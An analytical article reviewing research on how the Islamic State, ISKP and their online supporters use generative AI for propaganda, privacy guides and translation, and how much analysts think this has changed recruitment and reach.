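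Besides jihadists, the Insight covers the extreme right and the True Crime Community, an online subculture in which some people idolise murderers. The jihadist clips featured the perpetrators of the 2016 Orlando and 2019 Sri Lanka attacks, and one of the Crocus City Hall gunmen. In at least one case, the maker reused an official IS video, adding the IS executioner known as "Jihadi John" and leaving the logo of al-Furqan, an official outlet, visible.

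Lucini and his colleagues describe the jihadist clips as widespread but give no counts. They are also unsure how to classify the clips' makers, calling them supporters but concluding that the videos glorify violence without any particular affiliation to the cause. The second description seems closer to the evidence, since the same dance and victim counts appear in clips about school shooters. ISD uses the name "Slop Jihad" for the broader range of jihadist material made with AI, including dance videos and cartoon copies of official releases.

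The GNET Insight *Create, Share, and Support* (2026), by Bolpagni and Grazia Ludovica Giardini, is about CapCut, a video-editing app from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It covers only pro-IS material, specifically "no-brand" propaganda, which shows recognisable jihadist figures or symbols but carries no logo from IS or a pro-IS outlet. In *Analysing the Online Thugur of the Salafi-Jihadi Digital Ecosystem*, an article for the research network VOX-Pol, Bolpagni, Ristuccia and Giardini found this unbranded material especially common on TikTok. They also found a different kind of AI repackaging on Instagram, where supporters had built chatbots to answer questions about well-known jihadist books.

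CapCut's connection to generative AI is much looser than Viggle's. The features that Bolpagni and Giardini quote from CapCut's publicity are ordinary editing tools: filters, effects and transitions. Advertising Week's *Revealing the Creative Trends on CapCut in 2025* found that users in general relied most on basic functions such as adding text and overlaying images. The AI features they used most included automatic captions and text-to-speech. In March, Çelebi (2026) reported in *ByteDance’s Dreamina Seedance 2.0 comes to CapCut* that CapCut had since added Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance model that generates video. Viewers therefore can't tell from a CapCut logo on a pro-IS clip whether the maker generated new footage or just trimmed an old IS video and added music.

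## How far supporters have taken up AI, and how much analysts think it matters

Supporters have also written advice for each other about AI tools. This advice shows what they want from AI and what they fear more directly than a finished clip does. Since the first guide in 2023, they have worried most about privacy.

### Guides and courses

In August 2023 the Qimam Electronic Foundation published an article on using ChatGPT safely, according to *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a 2026 paper by Broekaert and Clarke for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. The article gave basic privacy advice and took no position on whether AI was haram. Qimam is an unofficial media house, one of only two that deal exclusively with technology and online security (Bolpagni, *Islamic State Information Technology*, 2025).

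This is presumably the guide that Tech Against Terrorism's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI* attributes to a pro-IS tech support group. Minniti credits it to IS itself. Qimam published another guide, in English and Arabic, on 15 April 2025, with a title that mentioned both AI tools and their dangers. BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* reports that Qimam was deeply concerned about the data these tools collect, but wrongly describes the outlet as one of IS's media arms.

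Supporters don't always trust Qimam. Bolpagni reports that many users reacted when it published a negative review of a messaging app in July 2025, and that some doubted its reliability. Supporters may have been similarly suspicious of its advice on AI.

Researchers describe ISKP's AI courses differently. Minniti writes that from 2023 the group explored online AI training for its propagandists. Bolpagni and Ristuccia refer to "AI-powered courses", which sounds more like courses taught with AI than courses about it. In Dass and Basit's more modest account, ISKP shared manuals that urged supporters to learn about AI and take free online courses. None of them reports what the courses taught or how many people took one. Broekaert and Clarke mention earlier ISKP classes on designing propaganda and expect future ones to cover AI, which suggests they didn't know of any that already had.

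### ISKP's technology bulletin

Unlike Qimam, Al-Azaim is the media arm of an IS branch, ISKP, and can speak for it. It publishes technology advice in *Light of Darkness*, a bulletin inside its English-language magazine, *Voice of Khurasan*. Nunez-Guerra (2025) analysed the bulletin's seven issues from July 2023 to June 2025 during a research stay at the Spanish authority that handles the removal of illegal online content.

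The early instalments of ISKP's technology series mostly covered cyberattacks and personal data, and later ones turned to messaging apps and the removal of jihadist posts. For nearly two years, as ChatGPT became widely known, the series gave these subjects more attention than AI. The seventh instalment was the first to make AI its main subject. It was also the longest, at 17 pages, and the first to appear at the front of the magazine rather than the back.

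The seventh issue called learning about AI *fard al-ayn*, a religious duty for every individual Muslim, like daily prayer. It suggested using AI to translate texts, write persuasive messages and analyse opponents' arguments, but warned readers not to rely too heavily on automation. It also compared four chatbots, mainly on how their makers handled users' data, and described two as unsuitable for anything sensitive.

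Al-Azaim soon withdrew the religious claim. Broekaert and Clarke reproduce a notice explaining that the magazine had used the term by mistake, and report that some researchers attribute the retraction to ridicule from other jihadist groups. The rest of the bulletin remained in circulation. Nunez-Guerra's Insight, published four months later, doesn't mention the retraction. In September 2026, ISD's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* still reported that some jihadist groups had described AI use as an obligation. ISKP encourages supporters to use AI but no longer calls it a religious obligation.

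Broekaert and Clarke found ISKP's advice on AI amateurish. One article suggested asking a chatbot for business ideas, such as modest fashion, and mentioned translation and media campaigns in little detail. They also used Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, to check an ISKP passage on the need to understand AI. Pangram classified the whole passage as AI-generated, though such programs make mistakes.

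The next issue of *Voice of Khurasan* also devoted its whole technology bulletin to AI. It probably appeared in early 2026, since *Four Years of Voice of Khurasan* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, lists the June issue as the last of 2025. Politico reported on ISKP's advice in February 2026. According to Newser's *ISIS Affiliate Pushes Recruits to Embrace AI* (2026), one edition compared AI to fire, which can light a home or burn it down.

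Small Wars Journal's *ISIS-K and AI* (2026), another summary of Politico's story, describes advice to use chatbots for research and propaganda without giving them sensitive information. Experts saw this as a shift from scepticism to active endorsement, although ISKP had already endorsed AI the previous June and Qimam had given supporters similar advice about sensitive information in 2023.

### Why ISKP has published so little about AI

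Nunez-Guerra attributes the scarcity of AI-related material in ISKP's media to the group's deep distrust of outside systems and its belief that its existing tools are good enough. Both reasons are plausible. The bulletin's warnings about chatbot companies support the first, and the second fits with the fact that Al-Azaim was publishing in several languages well before ISKP recommended AI for translation. However, these are inferences from what ISKP publishes, and the people who run its media may have other reasons.

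Distrust may become less of an obstacle. In April 2026, Broekaert and Clarke found users of the main pro-IS Rocket.Chat server discussing AI models that run on a person's own computer. One user liked them because no company would see his questions or report him to the authorities.

Arrests are another likely reason. *Voice of Khurasan* published 19 issues in 2022 and 12 in 2023, but only four in 2025. ICCT attributes the decline to operations that killed or arrested Al-Azaim's staff and broke up its translation and distribution networks. ISKP had good reason to replace its propaganda team with AI in 2025, if AI could do the work, but the magazine published no more issues that year after one that praised AI. ISKP may have used AI for other work, since ICCT also found that the group had turned towards local audiences and closed channels.

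The Soufan Center, a New York research centre, gave a very different account in July in *Islamic State Khorasan Remains a Persistent Adversary as It Continues to Adapt* (2026). It wrote that ISKP "continues to flourish" online, and that handing propaganda work to AI would give its members more time to plan attacks. ISKP may have recovered since ICCT's analysis in February, but the Soufan Center gives no figures for ISKP's output. The number of issues is a crude measure, but it is better evidence than a general impression that the group is thriving.

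### Has AI transformed recruitment?

Minniti makes some of the strongest claims in GNET's series. He writes that AI makes radicalisation "significantly more effective than traditional methods" and plays a crucial role in ISKP's recruitment. He says that AI profiles social media users and tailors propaganda to them, and that chatbots can talk to potential recruits at any hour.

Minniti's evidence is much weaker. He cites the 2023 guide to show that IS uses social media data to customise propaganda in real time, but that guide was about privacy and came from Qimam. The four entries in his timeline of AI propaganda are the training courses and the bulletins about Moscow, Bamiyan and Kandahar. A news bulletin gives every viewer the same message, so it isn't evidence that ISKP tailors its propaganda to individuals. Minniti doesn't identify any chatbot that ISKP has operated, or anyone who joined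 the group after talking to one. The supporters' chatbots on Instagram answer questions about books, which falls short of recruiting people.

Some of his examples don't involve generative AI. After attacks on Kabul airport and a Shia mosque in Kunduz in 2021, ISKP aimed propaganda at disillusioned Taliban members and exploited hostility towards Shia Muslims. That was more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so human propagandists could already choose an audience and write for it.

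Minniti also doesn't clearly distinguish the AI that platforms run from the AI that ISKP might use. A platform's recommendation system decides which posts each user sees, based on the user's past behaviour. Supporters can try to exploit it by choosing popular hashtags, but they don't control it or have access to its data. Minniti gives no evidence that ISKP has a profiling system of its own.

Broekaert and Clarke also expect IS to try, in the longer term, to use personal data to aim messages at very small groups. They add that many of the bots IS supporters have used on Telegram follow fixed rules. An automated account that sends out links to propaganda can't adapt a conversation to the person on the other end, though it may look like an AI recruiter.

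### The four phases of adoption

Dass and Basit reached a more cautious conclusion than Minniti from much of the same evidence. They used a four-phase model of how terrorists adopt technology, which Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, Colin Clarke and Matt Shear had published in 2020:

1. **Early adoption:** the group tries a new technology, and most attempts fail or disappoint.
2. **Iteration:** commercial versions improve, and the group refines how it uses them.
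3. **Breakthrough:** the group becomes proficient and succeeds much more often.
4. **Competition:** governments and companies introduce countermeasures, to which the group has to adapt.

Dass and Basit placed certain groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan between early adoption and iteration. Khurasan TV's bulletins were improving but still clumsy. Baloch insurgents, who are fighting for independence from Pakistan, had circulated a basic video with an AI presenter, and the Pakistani Taliban had not adopted AI. Dass and Basit also assessed drones, which had so far caused little damage in Pakistan. One alliance of Pakistani militants had carried out at least six suspected drone attacks between July and September 2024.

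Analysts attribute slow adoption partly to a lack of technical expertise and to the availability of guns and other weapons that do more damage for the money. This explanation fits drones well but not AI presenters, which cost little and need hardly any expertise.

Dass and Basit conclude that AI's effect on propaganda and recruitment "is yet to be seen". They suggest that polished AI videos might attract younger people, and mention a 19-year-old whom Pakistani police arrested in 2023. ISKP's propaganda had drawn him in, and he later joined its media team. But he was arrested before the first known AI bulletins appeared, so his case is better evidence about ordinary propaganda.

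The researchers who proposed the model warn against dismissing early failures, and IS's use of drones shows why. Broekaert and Clarke quote Gartenstein-Ross admitting that he and other analysts had brushed aside concerns about drones because they imagined terrorists copying large American military aircraft, whereas IS adapted small drones.

However, the model has no phase in which a group gives up on AI. If every disappointing attempt counts as early adoption, failure can never show that a group has lost interest. Commercial video generators have improved greatly since May 2024, which meets one condition for iteration, but Khurasan TV seems to have stopped within weeks. Its maker may have given up, lost his channel or moved somewhere researchers couldn't follow, and the model offers no way to distinguish these possibilities.

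### Counting videos, viewers and recruits

Analysts can measure how much AI material supporters make, how many people see it, or what it leads those people to do. These measures can differ widely. For example, an account might post hundreds of pictures that nobody looks at.

The earliest large count, by Tech Against Terrorism, measured only volume. In 2023 the organisation had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist channels. The total included neo-Nazi material, and the organisation didn't estimate how much other propaganda the same channels carried. It called its findings "tentative experimentation" that probably pointed to future misuse. That was a fair description in 2023, when the IS examples were the privacy guide and one leader's message that a supporter said he had transcribed with software.

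Tech Against Terrorism also warned that AI could defeat hash databases by producing endless variations of known material. ISD found a possible example in 2026, when cartoon versions of official IS propaganda appeared to get past moderation on TikTok. Its researchers could not establish why.

ISD's study, published in September 2026, has some of the best figures on reach. Over six months, its researchers searched TikTok for the names of attackers and related hashtags, and followed the platform's recommendations. They found 150 jihadist videos made partly or wholly with AI, posted by 71 accounts. The videos had more than 5.4 million views, an average of about 36,000 each. All 71 accounts were gone by 8 September.

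IS supporters made only some of these videos. ISD calls makers "purists" if they support IS, al-Qaeda or a similar group and want to spread its propaganda. Others belonged to Total Christian Death, an offshoot of the True Crime Community whose members celebrate killers of Christians, often as revenge for attacks on Muslims. A third group had no firm ideology and posted the clips to provoke people or get attention. ISD doesn't say how many of the videos or views came from each group, so the 5.4 million views can't be used to measure IS supporters' reach.

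The most popular videos featured Zahran Hashim, who led the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. One clip, with 187,000 views, showed him in a football crowd beside the Christchurch gunman. An account that posted 25 cartoon versions of official IS propaganda received about 137,000 views in total, or roughly 5,500 per video. The jokes may have drawn far more views than the propaganda, though one account is weak evidence.

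Supporters can also reach large audiences with old footage, without using AI. In its earlier study of IS networks in 2026, ISD described a Bengali-language Facebook account that drew 359,000 views in a month with eight excerpts from official IS videos. That is about 45,000 views per excerpt, more than the average for the AI videos on TikTok. An Instagram clip of a waving IS flag, set to a slowed-down nasheed, had 231,000 views. The comparison with the AI videos is rough because platforms count views differently and ISD picked out successful accounts.

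ISD nevertheless sees the AI videos as a sign of "a fundamental transformation in the aesthetics of jihadist propaganda". The videos do look very different from an-Naba, but 150 are too few to show that jihadist propaganda as a whole has changed. ISD's own census includes more than 107 unofficial IS outlets, and ISD reports that most have kept to similar designs.

ISD has a better argument for taking the videos seriously. It cites a United Nations monitoring team, which found some evidence that ideology matters less in recruiting younger people and that violence itself can attract them. If so, a clip with no religious message could still draw a teenager towards IS. But ISD's researchers recorded what people posted and watched, and did not track viewers to see whether this happened.

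Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence that AI-assisted propaganda and translation have increased IS's audience, brought in more recruits or led more people to violence. They argue that AI has mostly made existing work faster. They searched the channels of the main pro-IS Rocket.Chat server in five languages but not its private chats, where recruiters might talk. They also suspect that official IS media have used AI for pictures and translation, but they rely on detection software and visual clues and acknowledge that they can't be certain.

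The analysts take the threat seriously and consider it highly likely that IS or its supporters will use AI to run large networks of fake accounts. They also point out that a small improvement in propaganda could have lethal results even if it won over only a handful of people. That is true, but a better translator or a more talented video editor could have the same effect.

ISKP's AI bulletins don't discuss attacks, but ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

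Antonia Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram rather than monitoring channels. She spoke to them mostly in 2023 and 2024, and some came from the faction that became IS's West Africa branch. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), she argues that AI has become part of how the organisation works, not only its propaganda. ICCT's summary of what appears to be the same research adds that jihadist groups have given their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and outsiders can't easily check their accounts. But if they are right, ISKP may have been only the first IS branch to publish advice on AI, after others had already received it in private.
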